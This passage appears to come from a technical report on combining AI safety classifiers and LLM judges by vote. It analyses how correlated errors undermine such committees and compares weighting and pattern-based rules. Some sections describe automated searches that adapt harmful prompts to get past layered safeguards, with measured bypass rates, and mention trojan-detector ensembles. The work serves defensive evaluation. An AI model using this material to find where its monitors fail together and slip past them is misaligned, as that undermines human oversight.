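Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss for nine language models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in AlphaNLI it picks the better of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the model picks the better of two responses.

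| Dataset | Mean phi | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best judge on only one dataset, by 0.2 percentage points, which Kohli considers within noise. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, since identifying the best one requires the correct answers. The last column, which doesn't have that problem, comes from a simulation in which the judges keep their own error patterns at each level of difficulty but vote independently. The real panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the simulated one.

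The judges' errors were concentrated on the same items. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. An operator who treats a unanimous vote as near-certain to be right could therefore be badly overconfident.

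More judges would have helped little. Five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, nine were worth 2.18, and at this correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.56. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the mean correlation (phi) from 0.391 to 0.456.

Smarter ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's error rates from the votes alone. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the prediction for independent judges. A third method, which based the weights on the correlations between judges, closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

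Some of the measured correlation may come from the labels. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, where the "correct" answer may be the choice of a narrow majority. If nine judges all choose the other defensible answer, their answers count as nine shared errors. Mislabelled items in a safety benchmark would inflate phi in the same way. But labels can't explain all of the correlation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

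None of these tasks is harm detection, and all nine members are general language models given the same instruction. A guard model, a probe and a rule might share fewer mistakes. The study is a good reason to measure the correlation before using nine members, but its figure can't be used for a safety committee.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce correlation in Kohli's panel. On MNLI, the two OpenAI models had a phi of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges that were together worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth, because the best judges' errors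 fell on the same hard items.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Replacing members with newer, stronger models may therefore reduce each member's errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

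These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They aren't values of phi, and they don't measure how often both models are wrong. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the percentage would always be 100%.

When wrong votes on a multiple-choice question scatter over several options, a correct minority can still have the most votes. This can't happen in a vote between safe and unsafe, where all wrong votes go to the same option. The difference affects how well evidence about multiple-choice questions carries over to safety votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice case where wrong votes mostly didn't scatter. Models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most common answer among 15 models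 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Hard items cause correlation too

Members can share mistakes without sharing training data or design, because some items are harder than others. Suppose two members each miss 5% of the easier three-quarters of unsafe items and 65% of the hardest quarter, with independent mistakes within each group. Each member misses 20% of the unsafe items overall. Both miss the same 10.75%, and phi over all the unsafe items is 0.42.

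This correlation hurts the committee as much as any other, but the remedy is different. Replacing one member with a model from another company won't help if the same requests are hard for that model too. A member might help if those requests are easy for it, perhaps because it receives information the others lack, such as the monitored model's activations or the rest of the conversation.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tried to separate difficulty from shared weaknesses in the defences. The study protected a small open-weight chat model with seven safeguards: a guard model, two probes, two statistical filters, a safety instruction added to the prompt, and a method that votes over altered copies of the prompt. An automated search adapted prompts for 100 harmful requests to each safeguard in turn, and the study recorded which requests ended in a harmful answer.

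Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. A pair's correlation is evidence of a shared weakness only if it exceeds 0.620, the average correlation between repeated runs of the same search against the model with no safeguard. The highest pair exceeded this baseline by only 0.026, while correlations between individual pairs of no-safeguard runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

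Most of the correlation reflected how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Controlling for this reduced the average phi of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a fall of 71%. On a second chat model, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the fall was 34%. The share of the correlation due to how easily requests succeed therefore depends on the protected model.

Kohli found a much smaller role for difficulty, which explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI. The two studies explain different quantities, a loss of accuracy in Kohli and a correlation in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, and they measure difficulty differently. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, while the other study used each request's success against the protected model. Kohli's grouping can't detect items that are easy for people but hard for every language model,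 so such items may account for some of the correlation left over in the panel.

### What "failing together" can mean

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes three measurements and shows that none can replace another. The comparison of separately adapted prompts measures whether the same harmful requests can get past two safeguards when someone rewords the request for each. The second measurement gives both safeguards exactly the same prompt, as the joint-miss formula requires. The third, which an operator wants to know, is how often requests get through when someone adapts the wording to all the safeguards at once.

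When every safeguard received the same 800 prompts, one of the probes and one of the filters had a phi of exactly 1 with each other. Both thresholds were too high to block any of these prompts, so the result was always that of the unprotected model. Without a test of the unprotected model, a reader might mistake this for a shared blind spot.

Against prompts adapted to the combined system, the six safeguards other than the guard model together let 57% of requests through. When each safeguard was tested separately, 47% of requests got past all six. The strongest of the six let 65% through on its own, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as expected from the separate tests. The study also combined safeguards into four pairs, and no pair let fewer requests through than its stronger member did alone.

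Correlation had the opposite effect on harmless prompts. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one refused 60% of these prompts. Independent refusals would have given 81%, but the safeguards refused many of the same prompts. In the table above, shared false alarms likewise lower the false-alarm rate of the any-vote rule. The full stack still refused 83%, because interactions between the safeguards more than cancelled this reduction.

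The guard model seemed to be the exception. It let through only 3% of requests, and its phi with the other safeguards was between 0.014 and 0.110. But a safeguard that almost never fails has few failures to share, so these low values are weak evidence that it judges requests differently. When the study used a second family of automatically written prompts, the guard's failure rate rose to 19%, even though this search made about one-thirtieth as many attempts. The other six safeguards all let fewer requests through, as expected from a smaller search. An operator who kept the guard because of the first test would have expected about a sixth of the failures found in the second.

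### Why disagreement is weak evidence of useful diversity

Measuring phi requires labelled items. Disagreement between members can be measured without labels, but it does not directly show whether they make the same mistakes. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges' verdicts on 200 responses from a chat model that had been under pressure to agree with the user. Cohen's kappa was 0.24 and 0.28 between Llama Guard and two general models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.80 between the two general models.

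Llama Guard's low kappas may mean that it is the most valuable addition to a committee, since the other two classifiers nearly duplicate each other, but they may also mean that it applies an unsuitable definition of harm or is often wrong. A member that flagged items by coin toss would have a kappa and a phi of about zero with every other member.

The comparison is even weaker because only two of the 200 responses (1%) were unsafe according to the study's answer key. If the key is right, nearly all the disagreements are false alarms, which contain almost no information about whether Llama Guard would catch harm that the others miss. Kappa is also unstable when one label is this rare. In the other four scenarios that Li and colleagues tested, the average kappa among the same three judges was between 0.72 and 1.00.

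High agreement between two classifiers does not show that they share mistakes, because they also agree when both are right. If two classifiers make independent errors, each on a random 10% of a balanced test set, they agree on 82% of the items, which gives a kappa of 0.64.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared mistakes without labels. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. With the models' written answers, this check certified 30% to 78% of the shared errors. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Using it for safety classifiers would require pairs in which exactly one item is unsafe, and ordinary traffic doesn't come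 in such pairs.

Whether disagreement helps also depends on whether the majority is right. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, prove that a majority's error rate equals the members' average error rate, minus the average share of members who dissent when the majority is right, plus the average share who dissent when it is wrong. The first kind of dissent is good because the majority overrules a mistaken member, and the second is bad because it overrules a correct one.

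In a committee of Llama Guard and the two general models, a majority vote would usually follow the general models, since they rarely disagree. Llama Guard would decide the verdict only when the other two split. Under an any-vote rule, each of its flags would be enough to decide the verdict, including its false alarms. Its disagreements with the general models can therefore have almost no effect under a majority vote, yet improve or worsen the results under an any-vote rule.

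### The limits on a majority vote

A committee's error rate can vary widely even when its members' error rates are fixed. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, derived the best and worst cases for members of equal accuracy. If five members each miss 20 of 100 unsafe items, they cast 100 wrong votes in total. A majority misses an item only if at least three members miss it, so the majority can miss at most 33 items. It misses none if no item gets more than two wrong votes, and about 6 on average if the members' errors are independent.

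For an odd number n of members that each have error rate e, the general limits are

$$\text{worst}=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2n}{n+1}\,e\right),\qquad \text{best}=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{2n}{n+1}(1-e)\right)$$

In the worst case, a majority vote of five classifiers is wrong 1.67 times as often as each member, and the factor approaches 2 for very large committees. In the best case, the wrong votes are spread so evenly that the members' errors are negatively correlated. This is better than independent errors but hard to find in practice, and the average correlations that Kohli and Gorbett et al. measured were all positive.

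Even error rates and phi together don't determine the result. In an earlier paper, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way that three classifiers can each be right on six of ten items. There are 28, and the majority's accuracy ranges from 40% to 90%. In these three, every pair of classifiers has the same phi, 0.17:

| Number of items with | Case A | Case B | Case C |
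|---|---|---|---|
| All three members right | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Two right | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| One right | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| None right | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Majority accuracy | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The effective number of votes is also 2.25 in all three cases. Phi and other pairwise statistics describe members two at a time, but a majority vote of three depends on how many are wrong at once. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten measures of diversity in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* because the field had no generally accepted definition of diversity.

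An operator with labelled items can avoid the problem by counting how many unsafe items received no flags, one flag, two flags and so on, and doing the same for safe items. These counts give the committee's miss rate and false alarm rate on those items at every threshold, without any assumption about correlation. Phi is still useful for finding which members duplicate each other.

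## When a vote beats the best member, and when it outvotes it

Counting flags gives a committee's error rates at every threshold, but it doesn't show whether the best member alone would have made fewer mistakes. A majority vote can correct some of the best member's mistakes, but it can also overrule some of its correct decisions. Which happens more often depends on how accurate the other members are and how often they are wrong on the same inputs.

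### Condorcet's jury theorem and its premises

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same probability of being right, above one half, and are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with each pair of added voters and approaches 1. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 64.8% of the time, among five 68.3%, and among 101 about 98%.

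Different classifiers vary in accuracy, so a majority vote can do much better than the average member and still do worse than the best one. This changes what the theorem can show, because beating one voter is the same as beating the best voter only when all voters are equally accurate.

Measured error correlations show that the independence assumption fails too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it as a tempting mistake to assume that votes are statistically independent because no voter influences another. Voters who never communicate still see the same evidence, and if it is misleading, many of them err at once. The same applies to five classifiers on separate servers that all receive the same disguised prompt.

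The premise that each member is right more than half the time can fail even when every member's overall accuracy is above 50%. A common version of the theorem assumes independence only within the unsafe items and within the safe ones, so each member must be right more than half the time in both groups. On the 850-item benchmark in the first section, ShieldGemma 9B had an overall accuracy of 52.5% but caught only 3.5% of the unsafe items. Three independent members with that detection rate would catch 0.4% of unsafe items by majority vote.

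Satisfying one premise can also make the other harder to satisfy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Votes are closer to independent within each kind of item, such as easy or hard ones, but on the hard kind, members may be wrong more often than right. In the earlier example, each member misses 5% of the easier three-quarters of unsafe items and 65% of the hardest quarter, with independent mistakes within each group. Each member misses 20% overall. A majority of three misses 18.5%, but adding more equally good members raises the miss rate, to 19.2% with five and 20.7% with nine. The rate approaches 25% as the committee grows, because the majority catches nearly all the easy items and misses nearly all the hard ones.

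### The condition for three members

Suppose three members have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ of being right, with independent errors, and the first is the best. The majority's verdict differs from the best member's only when the other two both disagree with it. If the best member is wrong and the others are right, the vote corrects an error, which happens with probability (1 − p₁)p₂p₃. If the best member is right and the others are wrong, the vote adds an error, with probability p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). The majority is therefore better exactly when

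$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\cdot\frac{p_3}{1-p_3}>\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

Each fraction is a member's odds of being right. A member that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, because it is right four times for every time it is wrong. The majority vote is more accurate than the best member when the product of the other two members' odds exceeds the best member's odds.

| Accuracies | Best member's odds | Product of the others' odds | Errors corrected | Errors added | Majority's accuracy |
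|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 4 | 5.44 | 9.8% | 7.2% | 0.826 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.6% | 14.4% | 0.792 |

The first committee is 2.6 percentage points more accurate than its best member, and the second is 10.8 points less accurate than its best member. The second committee is still more accurate than the average of its members, 0.7, so comparing it with that average would make the vote look successful.

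The same reasoning gives the accuracy the other members need. With four others instead of two, the vote overrules the best member when three or more of them disagree with it.

| Best member's accuracy | Needed from each of two others | Needed from each of four others |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| 95% | 81.3% | 76.9% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 86.3% |

A vote can beat its best member even if the others are considerably weaker, provided that the members' errors are independent. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy can gain from two partners even if each is wrong more than three times as often as it is. But if one member is far ahead of the rest, adding two more weak members only slightly reduces the accuracy that the weaker members need for the vote to beat the best one.

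### Misses and false alarms can go in different directions

Overall accuracy combines two error rates, and the condition applies to each separately. For misses, it applies to the odds of catching an unsafe item, and for false alarms, to the odds of clearing a safe one.

The error rates that Kang and colleagues measured on the American Bar Association's rules give a realistic example. The last row is a calculation that assumes independent errors, which real classifiers are unlikely to have:

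| | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| WildGuard | 36.5% | 1.3% |
| LLM Guard | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| Two of three | 27.8% | 0.2% |

Granite Guardian's odds of catching an unsafe item are 2.97. The other two classifiers have odds of 1.74 and 1.33, whose product, 2.31, is lower than 2.97, so the vote misses slightly more unsafe items than Granite Guardian does alone. But the other two almost never flag safe items, so the vote removes nearly all of Granite Guardian's false alarms.

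The same committee beats WildGuard on both error rates. WildGuard is the best member by the average of the two rates (18.9%, against 19.4% for Granite Guardian), while Granite Guardian is the best by miss rate. Whether the committee beats its best member therefore depends on how "best" is defined, so an operator has to choose the criterion before making the comparison.

Changing the voting threshold doesn't settle the comparison. If one flag were enough to mark an item unsafe, the committee would miss only 4.0% of unsafe items, but its false alarm rate would be 14.6%, slightly above Granite Guardian's.

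### Errors corrected and errors added

The odds condition needs independence, but the counting behind it doesn't. For any committee and any voting rule,

committee's errors = best member's errors − errors corrected + errors added.

A committee's vote is more accurate than its best member when it corrects more of that member's errors than it adds. Correlation between members and the number of members affect this comparison only by changing these two counts. On one dataset of 1,000 items, Kohli's panel of nine judges scored 6.5 percentage points below its best judge, so the vote added 65 more errors than it corrected.

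This form also shows that the vote suffers when the weaker members' errors are correlated with each other. Suppose this is true of the two weaker members in the winning committee, with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and that their errors are not correlated with the best member's. At a phi of 0.4, both are wrong on 17.4% of items instead of 9%. The vote then corrects the best member's errors on 11.5% of items and adds errors on 13.9%, so its accuracy falls to 0.776. Its advantage over the best member disappears at a phi of about 0.21, which is lower than the average Kohli measured on any of the four datasets. Two similar guard models can therefore outvote a stronger, different classifier often enough to make the vote less accurate than that classifier alone.

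A vote can still beat the best member when the odds condition fails. If the two 60% members in the losing committee were never wrong on the same item, they could never outvote a correct best member. They would both be right on 20% of items, and if that were unrelated to the best member's errors, the majority's accuracy would be 0.92. Real classifiers are unlikely to have errors that never overlap.

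With labelled items, an operator can count these changes directly, and should count them separately for unsafe and safe items. This gives four numbers: misses corrected, misses added, false alarms removed and false alarms added. On a small test set, a difference of a few items may be due to chance.

### Giving better members more weight

An alternative to dropping weak members is to give them less say. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If errors are independent, the two labels are equally likely and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is a weighted majority in which a member with accuracy p has the weight

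$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the logarithm of the member's odds. Berend and Sapir's *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* gives the equivalent rule without logarithms: multiply the odds of the members on each side and choose the side with the larger product. The three-member condition is a case of this rule. At accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weak members can't outvote the strong one, and the weighted vote always matches its verdict. At 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, any two members outweigh the third, so the weighted vote is an ordinary majority vote.

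Weighting helps more in a committee of five. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 70% of the time. An equal vote is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best member. The weights are 2.20 for the best member and 0.85 for each of the others, so the others overrule the best member only when all four disagree with it. The weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time.

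In a group of five, an equal vote gives the same result as a weighted vote when the three weakest members together outweigh the two strongest, because every majority then also has the larger total weight. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* examines when equal weights are enough for groups in general. For groups of up to five, *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* covers every rule that could be best, including following one expert and taking a majority of only the most competent members.

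A single weight per safety classifier is usually too crude, because its flag and its "safe" vote can differ in how much evidence they provide. On the 850-item benchmark, WildGuard flagged 94.2% of unsafe items and 15.4% of safe ones, so its flag multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by 6.1, while its "safe" vote divides them by 14.6. ShieldGemma flagged 3.5% of unsafe items and 14.1% of safe ones, so its flag was evidence that an item was safe. A weight based on its overall accuracy of 52.5% would be slightly positive, so its flag would wrongly count as evidence that an item was unsafe.

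### Why equal weights may still be the better choice

The theorem assumes the members' accuracies are known. In practice somebody has to estimate them, often from few labelled unsafe items. A member that catches 90% of unsafe items has a 12% chance of catching all of a sample of 20. Its estimated odds are then infinite, and the formula, applied literally, would let it overrule all the other members every time. Smaller errors also matter. With 20 items, a member whose true rate is 80% could plausibly be estimated at either 70% or 90%, and the higher estimate would give it 2.6 times the weight of the lower one.

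Log-odds weights also don't account for correlation between classifiers, so two near-copies of one guard model each get full weight, as if the second were new evidence. Equal voting has the same fault, but weighting makes it worse if the copies happen to score well on the labelled items.

Weights also go out of date. A provider may update the model behind a classifier, or users may start asking for different things, but a member that was given a high weight based on last year's traffic keeps it. These changes can also hurt an equal vote, but each member's influence is limited to one vote. Equal weights therefore make most sense when the members are roughly comparable and there are few labels. If one member is clearly far better than the rest, equal voting is hard to justify even with very little data.

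### What a count of votes leaves out

In an equal vote, two flags from weak members outweigh one flag from a strong member, even when the two together are weaker evidence. Suppose the members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 are equally accurate on safe and unsafe items, and the two kinds of item are equally common. An item flagged only by the strong member is then four times as likely to be unsafe as safe, while an item flagged only by the two weak members is four times as likely to be safe as unsafe. A two-of-three rule clears the first item and flags the second, which is the wrong choice in both cases if the two errors are equally bad.

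A committee of n members can vote in 2ⁿ different ways, while a count of flags has only n + 1 values. Five members have 32 vote patterns and six counts. Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, show how to use all the patterns:

1. For each pattern, estimate how often it occurs among unsafe items and among safe ones.
2. Divide the first share by the second, which gives the pattern's likelihood ratio.
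3. Rank the patterns from the highest ratio to the lowest.
4. Flag the patterns at the top of the list, going down until the false alarm rate reaches the limit.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule based on the same votes catches more unsafe items at the same false alarm rate. If the false alarm limit is reached partway through a pattern, the rule flags a random share of the items with that pattern. The proof doesn't require the members to be independent. Five members can produce 32 vote patterns, and there are over four billion ways to assign verdicts to them, but ranking the patterns leaves at most 33 rules to consider.

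The best rule can be counterintuitive. In one of their constructed examples, the first classifier catches 60% of positive items with a false alarm rate of 40%, and the second catches 70% with a false alarm rate of 60%. Flagging an item whenever the two agree, even if both classify it as negative, catches 70% with a false alarm rate of only 20%. No weighted vote with positive weights can express this rule. An operator who finds this pattern in safety data should probably suspect the labels first, but milder cases are plausible, such as a flag from one member that is weak evidence except when a particular other member does not flag the item.

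Barreno and colleagues prove that the any-vote rule and the unanimity rule are always among the best rules if members are independent and each flags unsafe items more often than safe ones. This is because the pattern with no flags has the lowest likelihood ratio and the pattern with all flags has the highest. Counting votes can therefore do harm only at the thresholds in between, which include the majority.

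Rare patterns limit the method. If a test set has 100 unsafe items, many of the 32 patterns will appear once or never, and their ratios will be mostly noise. Barreno and colleagues found that treating patterns with zero counts as a special case worked better than the usual correction of adding one to every count. Each added classifier doubles the number of patterns, so the method is practical for a handful of classifiers but not for dozens.

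### Learned combinations in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI was a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to find backdoors in AI models. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a trigger. The programme's detectors judged whole models as clean or poisoned, so they are related to safety classifiers but are not safety classifiers themselves. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares learned combinations of detectors with the best single detector over nine rounds of tests.

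They fitted two kinds of combination to the detectors' confidence scores. LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty that sets some detectors' weights to zero. The other used a support vector machine (SVM), after reducing the scores to fewer dimensions. Then they evaluated both on a held-out set of models. The measure is cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, so lower is better:

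| Round | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

On the data used for fitting, LASSO and the SVM each beat the best single detector in eight of the nine rounds. On held-out data, LASSO beat it in five rounds and the SVM in four. This comparison puts the combinations at a slight disadvantage, because the best detector in each row was chosen by its results on the held-out models. Against the detector that had looked best beforehand, the SVM also wins round 1, so both methods win five of the nine rounds.

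Reese and colleagues had expected from Condorcet's theorem that combining enough detectors would find trojans with a probability approaching one. They attribute the failures to overfitting and to similar detectors. Teams could submit many versions of a detector, and each version counted as a separate member, so every round contained at least one pair whose scores were almost perfectly correlated. Similarity alone doesn't explain which rounds went badly, though. Both combinations lost in Round 6, which had the lowest average correlation (0.69 on the fitting data), and won easily in Round 7, which had one of the highest (0.86).

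The method of combination also mattered. For rounds 3 and 6, the team tried random forests, which average many decision trees fitted to different samples of the data. A tree can learn to accept one detector's verdict unless a particular other detector strongly disagrees, so it is closer to ranking vote patterns than to weighting votes. The forests scored 0.148 in round 3 and 0.203 in round 6, beating the best single detector in both rounds, although LASSO and the SVM had failed to do so in round 6 with the same seven detectors. Forests limited to one team's detectors did worse, scoring 0.233 or higher in round 3 and 0.280 or higher in round 6.

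None of these tests included an equal vote, so TrojAI can't show whether learned weights work better than equal ones. It does show that a combination can beat every member on the data used to fit it but do worse than one of them on new data.

### Equal and weighted votes over 14 text detectors

*FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares equal and learned weights, using 14 detectors of machine-written text on 32,000 texts, half by people and half by language models. The equal vote picks the label chosen by more detectors, while the weighted vote uses weights fitted to training data. A final test used a separate benchmark, with other language models and partly different sources, without refitting the weights.

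| Texts | Best single detector | Equal vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources together | 61.8% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| Scientific papers | 79.5% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Stories | 72.2% | 57.9% | 66.3% |
| News | 59.1% | 56.2% | 56.0% |
| Reviews | 58.9% | 57.0% | 59.3% |
| Separate benchmark | 85.9% | 79.3% | 73.8% |

The equal vote never beat the best single detector, and the weighted vote did so once, by 0.4 points. Weights fitted to each source clearly helped on three of the four. On the separate benchmark, where the weights no longer suited the data, the weighted vote scored 5.5 points below the equal vote. The accuracies in that last row are somewhat inflated, because the study used the test labels to set thresholds for the detectors that produce scores.

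The equal vote has the weakness that ShieldGemma illustrated. All 14 detectors were right on more than half of the 32,000 texts, but only three caught more than half of the machine-written ones, so the equal vote missed 63% of machine-written texts. It raised false alarms on 16% of human ones. DetectGPT, the most accurate single detector, missed 37% and raised false alarms on 40%. The two accuracies are nearly equal, but the operating points are far apart. Requiring fewer votes to flag a text would have reduced the committee's misses.

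The best detector changes from one set of texts to another, and an operator has to choose one before seeing the new data. DetectGPT was the best choice on the 32,000 texts, but on the separate benchmark its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 79.3% for the equal vote. Rank, another detector, was the most accurate on scientific papers at 79.5%, but its accuracy on stories was 51.3%, compared with 57.9% for the equal vote. The vote was always less accurate than the detector that turned out to be best, but in these two cases it was more accurate than a detector chosen for its results on other texts. This protection against a bad choice is most useful when the accuracy of individual detectors varies as much as it did here, and less useful when one detector is reliably strong.

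### Aegis and weights that change in use

One answer to outdated weights is to keep adjusting them. *Aegis* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early scheme for doing this with safety classifiers at NVIDIA. Its three guard models ranked differently on different data. On the team's own test set, a model based on NVIDIA's NeMo43B had an F1 of 0.89 and the permissive version of Llama Guard had 0.76. On OpenAI's moderation set, the NeMo43B model had 0.71 and Llama Guard had 0.77.

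Each guard model starts with a weight of 1. For every item, Aegis picks one model at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that model's verdict. After receiving feedback on the correct label, Aegis multiplies each model's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets the speed of learning. With the team's η of 0.05 and a loss of 1 per mistake, a model that has made 20 more mistakes than another has 37% of the other's weight, and one that has made 100 more has less than 1%.

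Aegis doesn't count votes, and it is guaranteed only to keep up with the best member, not to beat it. Over T items and K models, its expected extra mistakes compared with the best single model in hindsight grow at most in proportion to √(T log K). Quadrupling the number of items doubles this bound, so the extra mistakes per item shrink towards zero. If two weaker models could together correct the best one, Aegis would not benefit.

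The scheme also needs a source of correct labels. In the test, GPT-4 supplied them, so the weights moved towards whichever guard model agreed most with GPT-4. For real use, Ghosh and colleagues suggest short periods in which a compliance team gives feedback, followed by much longer ones in which the current best model is used alone. They also tried adding random noise to the weights, which makes it easier to switch when a different model becomes the best and harder for an attacker to know which model will classify a prompt.

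Newer schemes for detecting machine-written text adapt to each text instead of over time. Li, Bao and colleagues describe EnsemJudge as choosing detectors and weights according to features such as a text's length and perplexity. Their own method, FIBER, estimates how likely the full pattern of 13 detectors' votes is under each label, and combines this with a fourteenth detector's score. There are 8,192 possible patterns, too many to estimate how often each occurs by counting, so FIBER uses a statistical model of how difficult texts are for detectors. Its accuracy on the 32,000 texts was 62.0%, 0.2 percentage points above DetectGPT's. On the separate benchmark it reached 82.7%, better than either vote but 3.2 points below the best single detector.

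## Measuring each member's contribution by removing it

Leave-one-out ablation is the usual way to test which members help a committee. The operator removes one member, recomputes the committee's errors, puts the member back and repeats this for each of the others. This is useful because each member uses computation, and a weak one may help outvote a better one. Comparing the committee with its best member doesn't show which of the other members help.

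### Recomputing the vote from a stored table

No classifier has to run again if the operator has stored every vote. The table needs one row per test item, with the item's true label and a column for each member that holds 1 for a flag and 0 for a "safe" vote. For a k-of-n rule, the steps are:

1. Add up the flags in each row, compare the totals with k, and count the committee's misses and false alarms.
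2. Pick a member and subtract its vote from each row's total.
3. Compare the new totals with the smaller committee's threshold, and count misses and false alarms again.
4. Record the change in each error rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other member, always starting from the full committee.

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran detectors of AI-generated images once on 2,000 images, stored the scores and computed every later comparison from those scores.

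The table needs every member's vote, but a committee that stops voting once the outcome is settled leaves gaps, so the operator must collect all n votes on at least a sample of items. A crash or timeout also needs its own code. An early version of the system that Singh and colleagues built stored failures as 0, which meant "certainly real", so every unreadable image became a confident negative vote. If a member rewrites the prompt, as some jailbreak defences do, the others have to be run again without it to measure its contribution.

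### Only pivotal votes matter

A member's vote is pivotal on an item if reversing it would change the verdict. Under a k-of-n rule, this happens when exactly k − 1 of the other members flag the item. If fewer do, the committee clears the item whichever way this member votes, and if more do, it flags the item anyway.

Let s be the number of flags from the other members and v this member's vote (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise). The full committee flags the item when s + v ≥ k. If the operator removes the member and keeps k, the smaller committee flags the item when s ≥ k. The two verdicts differ only when s = k − 1 and v = 1, so the committee loses only the flags that depended on this member. Removing a member without changing k can therefore only add misses and remove false alarms.

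If the operator instead lowers k by one, the smaller committee flags the item when s ≥ k − 1. Its verdict differs from the full committee's only when s = k − 1 and v = 0, where the removed member's "safe" vote had cleared the item. The smaller committee flags these items, and each new flag either corrects a miss or adds a false alarm. Lowering k therefore has the same effect as keeping the member and making it always flag, while leaving k unchanged has the same effect as making it always vote "safe".

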